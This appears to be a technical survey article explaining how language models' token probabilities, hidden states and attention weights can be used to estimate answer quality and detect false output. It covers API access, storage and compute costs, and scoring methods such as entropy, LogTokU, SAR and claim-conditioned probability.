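# Glass-box features of language models: logits, hidden states and attention as signals of output quality

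## What happens inside a language model as it writes, and what counts as good output

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to produce answers, translations, summaries and computer code. It also computes millions of numbers that the reader never sees. A glass-box feature is one of these numbers when it is used to judge the text. Most research concerns token probabilities, hidden states (the vectors that each layer of the network passes to the next) and attention weights (how much the network draws on each earlier token).

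A language model's false answers often read as smoothly as its true ones, and no correct answer is available for comparison when the model is in use. If some number inside the model were reliably lower for bad output, software could act on it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists four uses: declining to answer, revising an answer that its context may not support, asking the user what an ambiguous question means, and rechecking doubtful reasoning. Whether any internal number is good enough for these uses depends heavily on what "bad" means.

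### One token, step by step

Nearly all current language models use a transformer, a network design from 2017, to process a prompt such as "The capital of Australia is". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer's arithmetic in full.

First, the model looks up each token in a learned table to get a vector, called the embedding. In Gaperon, the Llama-style model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), this vector has 4,096 numbers. There would be little point in recording it, since the embedding for "capital" is the same in a true sentence as in a false one.

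The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Gaperon. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions using several parallel units called heads. At the position of "is", a head multiplies the current vector by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every position so far by another matrix to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's width, gives a raw score for each position. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up information from all the positions in those proportions. One head might put a weight of 0.6 on "Australia" while another puts almost none there.

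These attention weights are the first numbers worth recording. Over a text of 500 tokens, a single head computes 125,250 of them. They need careful interpretation because, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, a weight does not reflect the size of the vector it multiplies, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes very little.

The second part of the layer, the feed-forward unit, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original width. Researchers can also record the intermediate numbers, called neuron activations.

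Neither part replaces the vector that came in. Each adds its result to it:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

The result is the hidden state after that layer. Including the embedding, Gaperon has 33 such vectors per token, or 135,168 numbers. Methods that use hidden states often take the one at the last position because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so no other position can draw on the whole prompt.

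After the final layer the model rescales the last position's vector and multiplies it by one more matrix, which yields a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts logits into probabilities, by the same formula as in attention:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose for simplicity that the vocabulary held only "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding 10 to all three logits would change none of these probabilities, so the logits hold slightly more information than the probabilities do. Researchers usually record the logarithm of the probability, which is zero for certainty and falls as the probability shrinks. Here it is −0.14 for "Canberra" and −2.14 for "Sydney".

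The last step is to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about 12 runs in 100 would go on to name Sydney. The distribution is the same in the right and wrong runs, so its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, is 0.44 in all of them. The log-probability of the chosen token, however, differs between the right and wrong runs. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again. The probability of the complete answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step.

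Liang and colleagues order these measuring points by how much information they hold. The outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward units add up to the hidden state, but they can't be recovered from the sum. The hidden state determines the token probabilities, but the final rescaling discards the vector's length. Token probabilities in turn determine how probable each meaning is, but treating "10 cents" and "$0.10" as one answer discards the wording. An earlier point can therefore never hold less information than a later one. It can easily be harder to use, though, because somebody has to find the relevant signal among those 135,168 numbers. The survey gives the example of a maths question put to a very small model (half a billion parameters). The sampled answers all agreed on a wrong result, while the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. One example from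 one small model shows that the hidden state can contain a sign of uncertainty that is missing from the answers, but not how often this happens.

### Where the term "glass-box" comes from

The term "glass-box" is older than its use for language models. In December 1988, about fifty researchers met in Pennsylvania to discuss how to evaluate language-processing software. *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, the 1990 report by Palmer and Finin, distinguishes black-box evaluation, which compares inputs with outputs, from glass-box evaluation, which examines the internal workings. Glass-box evaluation was for developers, who wanted to assess the program itself and find its gaps while it was unfinished.

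Machine translation research applied the idea to single outputs. The standard way to grade a translation program is to compare its output with a reference, an existing human translation. But someone reading a news report in a language she does not know has no reference. *Confidence estimation for machine translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004) studied ways of telling whether a given output was correct, for whole sentences and for single words, on Chinese-to-English translations. *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems* (Specia, Cancedda and colleagues, 2009) then sorted the available clues by where they come from. Black-box features, such as sentence length or mismatched punctuation, need only the source sentence, its translation and perhaps some collections of text. Glass-box features may depend on the translation process itself.

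Specia and colleagues computed 54 glass-box features from a statistical translation system, not a transformer. The system assembled each translation from stored phrases and searched through many combinations, so the features included the probabilities of the phrases, the system's overall score for the sentence, and the share of search paths it had abandoned. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) later applied the term "glass-box" to neural translation models, and *Self-Evaluation of Large Language Model based on Glass-box Features* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to chat models.

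### What "good" can mean

Translation researchers noticed early that they disagreed about what they were predicting. Blatz and colleagues proposed several definitions of correctness because it is "not intuitively clear" what the term means for translations. In one set-up, they used an automatic score to label a fixed share of the sentences, 5 or 30 per cent, as correct and the rest as incorrect, so whether a sentence counted as correct depended on the chosen cutoff.

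The most direct alternative is to ask people for a rating. In *Sentence-Level Confidence Estimation for MT* (Specia, Cancedda and colleagues, 2009), professional translators rated how useful each sentence was to them on a four-point scale: 1 for a sentence that needs complete retranslation, 2 where editing is quicker than starting over, 3 for a little editing, and 4 for fit for purpose. For other sentences, the same group instead recorded how many seconds per word a translator took to repair the output. Ratings of chat answers often come from a second model. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4's scores as their standard to save the cost of human annotators, and they list this as a limitation of the study. A feature that agrees with those scores might reflect GPT-4's preferences.

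Even when a question has a definite answer, someone has to decide which outputs match it. If the answer key has "10 cents", the output "$0.10" is wrong under exact matching but right under a test of meaning. Liang and colleagues complain that papers use different matching rules, often without stating them clearly, and then compare the results as if they measured the same thing.

Faithfulness to a source is different from truth. If a press release gives the wrong date for an election, a summary that repeats the date is faithful but false, while one that silently corrects it is true but unsupported by the source. Either may be called a "hallucination", because the word covers both false output and output that the source does not support. Computer code is judged by another standard, whether it passes its tests. This is the easiest standard to apply, but a program can pass every test and still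 break on an input that nobody tried.

One signal may not track all of these. In another example from Liang and colleagues, a model answering an opinion question spreads its token probabilities over many phrasings, yet every answer takes the same side. The low token probabilities reflect freedom in the wording and are unrelated to the stance. A result such as "entropy predicts quality" is therefore incomplete without the kind of quality and the rule for judging it.

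### Scoring a signal

The usual measure for graded ratings is correlation. Pearson correlation is calculated by standardizing the signal and the ratings (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation), multiplying each pair of values and averaging the products. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. On English-to-Spanish sentences with the four-point ratings, Specia and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 for the best single glass-box feature and up to 0.4 for the best black-box one. A regression that combined the selected features reached about 0.6. Meteor, a standard metric, reached 0.38 on the same kind of data, even though it uses a reference translation.

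Those figures somewhat overstate how useful the glass-box features are. Removing these features from the combined model raised its typical error on the four-point scale only from 0.690 to 0.706. A feature can correlate well with quality on its own and still add almost nothing to a model that already uses sentence length and word frequency.

The choice of correlation coefficient also affects the result. Spearman's uses ranks instead of raw values, so a few extreme cases count for less. Huang and colleagues use the entropy of token probabilities as the signal and report correlations of 0.64 (Pearson) and 0.39 (Spearman) for one small chat model on one set of 80 questions. For a second model on a different set of 80 questions, Spearman's is higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.47 for Pearson's.

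When the label is simply right or wrong, the common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the signal ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a model gives six answers, three correct and three wrong, each with a confidence score:

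| Answer | Correct? | Original score | Rescaled score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | yes | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | no | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| D | yes | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| E | no | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| F | no | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Calibration gap | | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Three wrong answers and three correct ones make nine pairs. The wrong answer has the lower original score in every pair except C against D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. This is also the area under the curve that gives the AUROC its name, which plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of correct answers flagged at every possible cut-off. For example, flagging everything below 0.93 catches two of the three wrong answers (E and F) but also flags one correct answer (D).

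Real AUROC values tend to be lower. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, tested four separate quality-scoring programs, which are not glass-box methods, on Chinese-to-English translations. The best, MetricX-23-QE, got 0.81 on the output of a weak translation system and 0.72 on that of a strong one. An AUROC therefore depends on both the signal and the data set, and the same signal can look worse merely because the outputs got better. Garland and Berger also warn that two curves of different shapes can enclose the same area, so one of two signals with the same AUROC may be much better at catching the first few errors.

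AUROC depends only on how the scores order the answers, so it does not measure calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers scored 0.7 are right 70 per cent of the time. The original scores in the table rank the answers well but are far too high, averaging 0.93 when only half the answers are correct. One way to measure this gap is to split the answers into those scoring at least 0.5 and those scoring below, take the difference between average score and share correct in each group, and average the differences, weighted by group size. All six original scores fall in the upper group, so the gap is 0.93 − 0.50 = 0.43. The rescaled scores keep the same order, so their AUROC is still 0.89, but the gap shrinks to 0.10. The constant score is perfectly calibrated on these six answers but does not distinguish between them.

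Whether a score must be calibrated or only rank answers correctly depends on its use. An editor who wants to check the most doubtful tenth of a batch needs only the ranking, but a patient who reads "93% certain" beside a diagnosis needs such diagnoses to be right about 93% of the time. Most glass-box features are not probabilities of being correct. An entropy of 0.44, for example, can't be read as a percentage. Calibration applies to these features only after someone has fitted a conversion to probabilities on answers with known labels. If the conversion preserves the order of the scores, the AUROC does not change.

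## Which quantities users can obtain, and what they cost

All these numbers are in the computer's memory while the model runs, but most users have no access to that computer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 methods for detecting false output and groups them by the access they need. Black-box methods use only text. Gray-box methods also use token probabilities and quantities computed from them, such as the probability of a whole answer. White-box methods, which make up half of the 16, use hidden states, attention weights or other numbers from inside the network.

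"Gray-box" is a slightly awkward term, since token probabilities are glass-box features too, but the distinction is practical. A company can return token probabilities with the text without releasing the model, whereas hidden states are mostly available only to people who run the model themselves. A black-box user can still prompt the model for a confidence estimate, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

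### What commercial interfaces return

Developers usually access a commercial model through an API, which lets their software send a prompt to the company's computers and receive the answer. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for one such API, lists token log-probabilities as an optional output. A developer who requests them gets the log-probability of each token in the answer, plus a list of the most likely alternatives and their log-probabilities. The optional outputs do not include hidden states or attention weights.

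OpenAI's chat interface returns at most 20 alternative tokens per position, according to pub.dev's *topLogprobs property*, which documents a third-party client. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for 20 from GPT-4.1 nano. An older interface, described in OpenAI's *Completions*, returns at most five, plus the chosen token if it is not one of them.

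OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, an older help page, suggested using log-probabilities to assess the model's confidence. This is no longer possible with the company's strongest GPT-6 models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in late November 2026, developers must leave out the log-probability settings unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". (Reasoning here means the text a model writes for itself before it answers.) GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but the log-probabilities then describe an answer written without reasoning, which may differ from the one the model would otherwise have given. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning tokens it returns, so users cannot read all the text the models generate.

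Google's support for log-probabilities is less clear. Google has published a guide, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, to getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. LangChain, which makes software for connecting to many models, documents a limit of 20 candidates per token for Gemini. But a developer reported in a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that those two models returned none on either of Google's platforms, while 2.5 Flash still worked. A second post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, concerns a newer Google interface that has no fields for them. Two forum posts are too little evidence to tell whether this is a policy or whether Google plans to add support. Providers have a commercial reason to restrict log-probabilities, because a competitor can train a copy of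 a model more easily from its token probabilities than from its text alone.

With a list of 20 candidates, the log-probability of the chosen token is still exact, and so is anything computed from it, but entropy needs the whole distribution. Suppose the 20 probabilities add up to 0.95, the smallest of them is 0.01, and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. The missing 0.05 adds 0.23 to the entropy if five more tokens have 0.01 each, but 0.74 if all the remaining tokens share it equally. The entropy in the Canberra example was only 0.44, so an error of this size can matter.

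### Recording the internals of an open-weight model

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, and whoever runs the model can record any value it computes. The usual tool is a hook, a small function that runs each time a layer finishes and copies the layer's output. The widely used Hugging Face Transformers library also has built-in options to return hidden states and attention weights.

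Researchers often record hidden states only after the answer is complete. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of 22 detection methods, runs the model over the prompt and answer together and keeps the hidden states at the answer's positions. Running a model over supplied text is called teacher forcing. It takes only one run for a 500-token answer because all the tokens are already available, whereas generating that answer takes 500 runs in sequence. The hidden states are the same either way, apart from rounding, because no position can use information from later ones.

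This holds only if the model runs at the same numerical precision both times. A researcher who compresses the model to record hidden states, but not to generate the text, gets slightly different hidden states from those that produced the text. Compression can also cause errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compressed the parameters of 70-billion-parameter models to 4 bits each so that the models would fit into memory while they extracted hidden states. For one model on one data set, this produced invalid values, and they had to repeat the extraction at 8 bits.

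Attention weights are harder to obtain because fast attention code never stores them. The straightforward method computes a score for every pair of positions, writes the whole table to the graphics card's main memory and reads it back for the softmax. Moving the table back and forth takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention, a widely used program from 2022, instead goes through the positions in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. For each block it:

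1. computes the scores;
2. adds their exponentials to a running total;
3. multiplies each position's vector by its exponential and adds the result to a running sum;
4. discards the scores.

Whenever a block has a higher score than any before it, the program rescales the total and the sum to keep the numbers from getting too large. At the end it divides the sum by the total, which gives the same output as the straightforward method.

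The program never holds the final attention weights, because it discards each block's scores before processing the next. If the first block has scores of 2 and 1 and the second has a single score of 4, the first position's share of the softmax total is 0.73 after the first block and 0.11 after the second. By then the program has discarded the score it would need to calculate the new share. Users who want the weights must either switch to the slower code or save the queries and keys and recompute the weights for the heads of interest.

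Serving software, which answers many users at once, has the same limitation. Two popular programs, vLLM and SGLang, return log-probabilities for both prompt and answer tokens, and SGLang can also return hidden states, but both rely on FlashAttention-style attention code.

### Storage

Take a 500-token answer to a 1,500-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. It has 32 layers with 32 heads each, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At two bytes per number, a full record of the answer looks like this:

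| Quantity | Calculation | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 500 × 128,256 | 64 million | 128 MB |
| Hidden states | 500 × 32 × 4,096 | 66 million | 131 MB |
| Attention weights | 875,250 × 1,024 | 896 million | 1.8 GB |

For a 500-token answer to a 1,500-token prompt, each attention head produces 875,250 weights, because the first answer token can attend to 1,501 positions, counting itself, and the last to 2,000. The model has 1,024 heads, so the full record contains about 896 million weights. OpenAI puts a token at roughly four characters of English, so the answer takes about 2 kilobytes, and the full record is about a million times as large.

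Attention weights also grow fastest with length. If the prompt and answer were both ten times as long, the logits and hidden states would take ten times the space, but the attention weights would take a hundred times as much, or 179 GB.

Few people need to keep all this data. By default, Li and colleagues average the hidden states over the tokens of the answer, which leaves 4,096 numbers per layer, or 8 kilobytes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, DRIFT, reduces the hidden states from four layers of a 70-billion-parameter model to 49,164 numbers per answer. For attention, recording only the share of each head's attention that falls on the prompt takes 512,000 numbers instead of 896 million. Averaging discards information about where in the answer something went wrong, so it is better suited to judging the whole answer than to finding the false sentence.

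### Run time

Hussain and Kantarcioglu timed their detectors on Llama-3.3-70B with 1,634 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A classifier that uses token log-probabilities took 2.1 milliseconds per prompt, a probe on a single layer took 111 milliseconds, and DRIFT took 1.2 seconds. These times start once the hidden states are in memory. They report another 9.6 milliseconds per prompt for the shared extraction step, but this is almost exactly their one-off loading time of 15.6 seconds divided by 1,634, and elsewhere they call it a disk load. The reported times therefore seem to omit the time needed to run the model over each answer.

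The 111 milliseconds is also surprisingly long. A linear probe on one layer of this model multiplies 8,192 pairs of numbers and adds the results, which takes a modern processor microseconds. Li and colleagues timed their version of the same probe, SAPLMA, at 0.76 milliseconds per answer, though on a smaller model. Most of the 111 milliseconds is probably spent on data handling that better software could reduce.

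Li and colleagues also report a broader measure, Cost@100, which is the time taken to process up to 100 answers, including collecting any evidence a method needs beyond the original answer. They used Llama-3.2-3B on one H800 graphics card and averaged over four data sets.

| Method | Evidence needed | Cost@100 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (the average token log-probability on another scale) | Token log-probabilities | 4.5 |
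| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 4.6 |
| Asking the model for its confidence | One short extra reply | 10.9 |
| ICR Probe | Hidden states and attention weights | 13.0 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | One longer extra reply | 173.9 |
| Seven methods that use repeated sampling | Five extra answers | 434–453 |

An eighth sampling method, SAR, has a Cost@100 of only 5.1 seconds, apparently because that figure leaves out the time needed to generate its five extra answers. For SEP, one of the seven, the Cost@100 overstates how long the method takes in use. SEP is a probe that predicts from hidden states how much sampled answers would disagree. It needs the samples for training, but afterwards it scores a new answer in 0.87 milliseconds.

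The table also allows a rough comparison with the time it takes to generate an answer. The sampling methods take about 430 seconds to generate 500 extra answers, or 0.86 seconds each. Computing perplexity takes 0.045 seconds per answer, about 5 per cent of that. The answers averaged only 45 tokens, and the times would differ on a server that handles many requests together, but reading a signal from an existing answer is clearly much faster than generating more answers. The slower methods were not consistently more accurate.

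### Scoring a closed model's text with an open model

A user of GPT-6 Astra can get a substitute for its white-box measurements by running another model over its text. For example, she can run Llama-3.1-8B over her question and Astra's answer, and record Llama's log-probabilities, hidden states and attention weights at each token. This takes one forward pass and needs no cooperation from OpenAI.

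However, these probabilities come from Llama, which only reads the text that Astra wrote. Suppose Astra correctly names the winner of an obscure 1911 chess tournament and gives that name a probability of 0.95. Llama might give it 0.001 simply because the name hardly occurred in its training data. If both models have learned the same popular mistake, Llama will give the false answer a high probability. If Astra's probabilities were evenly split between two names and it sampled one of them, the text doesn't show the split. The user also can't supply Llama with Astra's reasoning, which might have made the answer far more predictable. The two models' probabilities are hard to compare even for a single word, because the models may divide it into different tokens.

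The loss is probably smaller when the task is to check a summary against its source. The reader has both texts, so what the author knew matters less.

Researchers can easily test a model on text it didn't write without noticing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested hidden states from Llama-3.3-70B on RAGTruth, a corpus of answers labelled by human experts. The corpus appeared by the summer of 2024, and Meta released Llama-3.3-70B that December, so other models almost certainly wrote the answers. The near-chance results are therefore evidence about Llama's hidden states when it reads other models' answers, and much weaker evidence about whether those states differ when Llama makes its own mistakes.

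## Scores computed from token probabilities

A 45-token answer comes with at least 45 token probabilities, and giving the answer a single score requires combining them. The common formulas differ in how much they depend on the average token, the worst token and the tokens the model could have chosen instead.

### From many probabilities to one score

Let p₁, p₂, …, p_T be the probabilities of the chosen tokens in an answer of T tokens. The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, or sequence probability:

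P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

A model trained on mostly sensible text should give sensible answers a higher probability, which is the reason for using P as a quality score. But every extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so long answers tend to score low whatever their quality. The mean log-probability reduces this effect by dividing by the length:

mean log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

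Perplexity is exp(−mean log-probability), so it ranks answers in the reverse order of the mean log-probability. A perplexity of 2 means the chosen tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a coin toss.

Average entropy uses the whole distribution at each step, including the tokens that the model did not choose:

average entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

where v runs over the vocabulary. Two tokens with the same probability can have very different entropies. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and a single rival has the other half, the entropy is 0.69. If 128,255 other tokens share the other half equally, it is 6.57. On the other hand, entropy ignores which token the model picked, so it was the same in the runs that named Canberra and those that named Sydney.

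When only a short list of candidates is available, *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) puts all the missing probability on one extra token and describes the resulting entropy as a likely slight underestimate. The underestimate isn't always slight, though, and could be as much as 0.59 for the 20-token list described earlier.

An average can also hide a single low-probability token. Fomicheva and colleagues therefore compute the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities, which is high when some tokens are near certain and others are very unlikely. A simpler option is the lowest token probability in the answer, which *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) uses as a baseline. The reasoning is that one wrong name or date can make a sentence false even if every other word was easy to predict.

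The last common score is the margin, the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens. It measures how close the second token came to being the top choice, whereas entropy reflects how many plausible alternatives there were. If the top token has a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.49, the margin is only 0.01, but the entropy is also low, at 0.74, because those two tokens hold nearly all the probability. If the top token still has 0.5 but fifty others have 0.01 each, the margin rises to 0.49 and the entropy to 2.65.

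Two four-token answers show how the scores can disagree:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.125 |
| Sequence probability | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Perplexity | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of log-probabilities | 0 | 0.85 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Answer B might be a stock phrase followed by a guessed surname, while Answer A might be a sentence with four harmless choices of wording. The first three scores can't distinguish the two. Entropy and margin might, but they depend on the other tokens' probabilities, which the table does not include.

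A trained quality model can use several of these scores at once. *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) added three to a model that predicts translation quality from the source sentence and its translation: the mean of the token log-probabilities, their standard deviation and the ratio of the two. On development data, the correlation with human ratings rose by 0.02 to 0.04 for translations from Sinhala, Nepali and Estonian and by 0.01 for translations into Chinese. It hardly changed for Romanian and fell by 0.01 for German. Token probabilities thus slightly improve a model that already uses both texts, mainly where the translation system had little training data.

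### What softmax discards

All the scores so far ignore the overall level of the logits, because softmax removes it. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two tokens with logits of 20 and 18, or 30 and 28. Softmax turns both pairs into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

The missing quantity appears if one takes the logarithm of the softmax formula:

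log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last term, the overall level of the logits, is 20.13 for the first pair and 30.13 for the second. The "energy" score, another baseline in *Lowest Span Confidence*, is the average of this term over the answer.

Ma and colleagues argue that the size of the logits indicates how much relevant text the model saw in training. When asked to name a US president, LLaMA-2 gave its most probable first name a probability of only 0.377, because many names are correct. When asked about the future of the universe, which is an unsolved problem, it gave one hypothesis a high probability. Token probability therefore made the easy question look riskier than the unsolved one. If high logits indicate plentiful training evidence, they could help distinguish questions with many correct answers from questions the model knows little about.

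Their method, LogTokU, treats the K largest logits as amounts of evidence α₁ to α_K, with a total of α₀. These define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. Two numbers follow from it:

EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

AU = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) × [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. EU is high when there is little evidence for any candidate, and AU is high when the candidates have similar amounts. A token's reliability is 1/(AU × EU), and the answer's score is the average over its least reliable tokens. In a medical answer, the method gave a low reliability to "Chromium", which LLaMA-2 was recommending for diabetes, but not to a comma that many other words could have replaced.

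EU is 0.050 for the logits 20 and 18 and 0.033 for 30 and 28, so LogTokU does separate the two pairs. But AU is 0.68 for both pairs, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two equal candidates, even though softmax gives one candidate 0.88. This is because LogTokU weights candidates in proportion to their logits instead of exponentiating them, which makes the leading candidates look much more alike. Since LogTokU both uses the overall level of the logits and drops the exponentiation, a better result does not show that the overall level was responsible.

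Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU on TruthfulQA with six Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, counting an answer as correct if its automatically measured similarity to a reference answer exceeded 0.5. LogTokU's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.80, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for entropy and 0.61 to 0.68 for token probability. In a second test, the models labelled the emotions in tweets, and the researchers used EU to decide whether the models should offer a second label. On all six models, this scored 2 to 11 percentage points higher than using probability or entropy, whichever did better.

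Their theoretical argument is weaker. The standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both pairs of logits. Ma and colleagues rewrite this loss as a sum of terms, one of which resembles a penalty on large logits, and conclude that training restrains the level. But the terms add up to the original loss, whose gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero, so the loss gives no direct reason for the level to rise or fall. For this reason, *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), which measures how logits change between steps, subtracts their average. The level might still be informative as a by-product of how the network computes logits, but only experiments can establish that.

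*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the evidence method to closed models by training an open model to imitate their answers and using the open model's logits. The level of these logits may not match the original's, because two models can have identical probabilities but logits at different levels.

Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, account for steps with several good next tokens without using logits. They sort the probabilities at each step and find the last large drop. If the chosen token is above the drop, its score is the total probability of all the tokens above the drop. Otherwise, its score is its own probability. The answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores. Suppose a translation could continue with a comma (0.35), "like" (0.30) or "such as" (0.25), and the next candidate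 has 0.02. The score for "like" is then 0.90 instead of 0.30.

Adding up the probabilities of the leading candidates works only if those candidates are good. Whisper Tiny, a small speech-translation model, translated a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it". After "There we", its leading candidates were "are", "have" and "go", which are plausible English but unrelated to the source. Adding up their probabilities therefore gave the bad translation a high score.

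### Giving some tokens more weight

Another approach keeps the ordinary probabilities but gives less weight to tokens that hardly affect the meaning. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a physics question with "density of an object". Nearly all the meaning is in "density", but a large part of the uncertainty can come from "of".

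Their method, SAR, deletes each token in turn and uses a separate language model to measure how similar the remaining text is to the original. A token's relevance is one minus this similarity. SAR divides each relevance by the total to get weights that sum to one, then takes the weighted average of the tokens' negative log-probabilities. Suppose the four words have negative log-probabilities of 0.2, 2.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The plain average is 0.68 and the weighted average is 0.39, because the unpredictable "of" has a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.25.

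In tests with four chat models on two sets of questions, this token weighting had an average AUROC of 0.678, which was better than the unweighted mean of the negative log-probabilities (0.644) but about the same as their unweighted sum (0.675). Each of these three scores was averaged over five answers per question. The full method reached 0.724, almost entirely because it also compares the five answers with one another.

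Claim-conditioned probability aims to isolate uncertainty about the fact itself, the only kind that matters for fact-checking. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish it from uncertainty about what to mention next and about how to word it, which can also lower a token's probability.

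To isolate it, they replace each word with its most probable alternatives, usually ten of them including the original. A language-inference model then compares each new version with the original claim. If the new version implies the original, the alternative is merely a different wording. If it contradicts the original, it is a rival fact. Otherwise it concerns something else, and the method ignores it. The score for a word is

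CCP = (probability of alternatives with the same meaning) / (probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning)

where the original word counts among those with the same meaning. Suppose a biography continues "He worked as a" with "physician" at 0.40, "doctor" at 0.20, "lawyer" at 0.15 and "small-town" at 0.25. For "physician", CCP is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80, which is twice the word's own probability. Function words such as "of" get a score of 1. The uncertainty of a whole claim is one minus the product of its words' scores.

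Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of famous people. GPT-4 split the biographies into single claims, and FactScore, an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia, labelled them. For three open models, CCP had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 for the plain probability of the claim. For GPT-3.5, CCP reached only 0.58, compared with 0.54, perhaps because OpenAI's interface returned just five alternatives for each token. On 100 English claims that people had checked, CCP reached 0.78 and FactScore 0.72, but 100 claims are too few to show that CCP is the better fact-checker. CCP added 3 to 8 per cent to the time needed to generate and score the biographies, excluding the time GPT-4 took to split them.

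### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True), which Liang and colleagues trace to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, is the probability that a model's reply begins with "True" when the user gives it its own earlier answer and asks whether that answer is true. This avoids the problem of alternative wordings, since a fact has the same truth value however the model phrases it. It requires a second run of the model, but only up to the first token of the reply.

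P(True) is the probability the model gives to the answer "True", not a confidence level it states in words. If that probability is 0.6, greedy decoding prints "True" every time, and only the probability shows the remaining doubt. The method assumes that the model can judge a claim it has just produced.

In the English biographies, P(True) barely distinguished true claims from false ones. Its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.55 for three of the four models and 0.61 for Vicuna 13B. It did better on Chinese biographies written by Yi 6B, where its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.52 for the probability of the claim. Claims in long biographies are a hard test, and P(True) might do better on short answers to factual questions.

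### Professional ratings of translations

Fomicheva and colleagues tested whether a translation model's internal values could predict translation quality as well as models trained on human ratings. They translated Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs, from English–German, with 23.7 million training examples, to Nepali–English, with 564,000. Three professional translators rated each translation from 0 (wrong) to 100 (perfect). If their ratings differed by more than 30 points, another translator replaced the most divergent rating. A second group of three also rated the test sentences. The researchers standardized each translator's ratings before averaging them.

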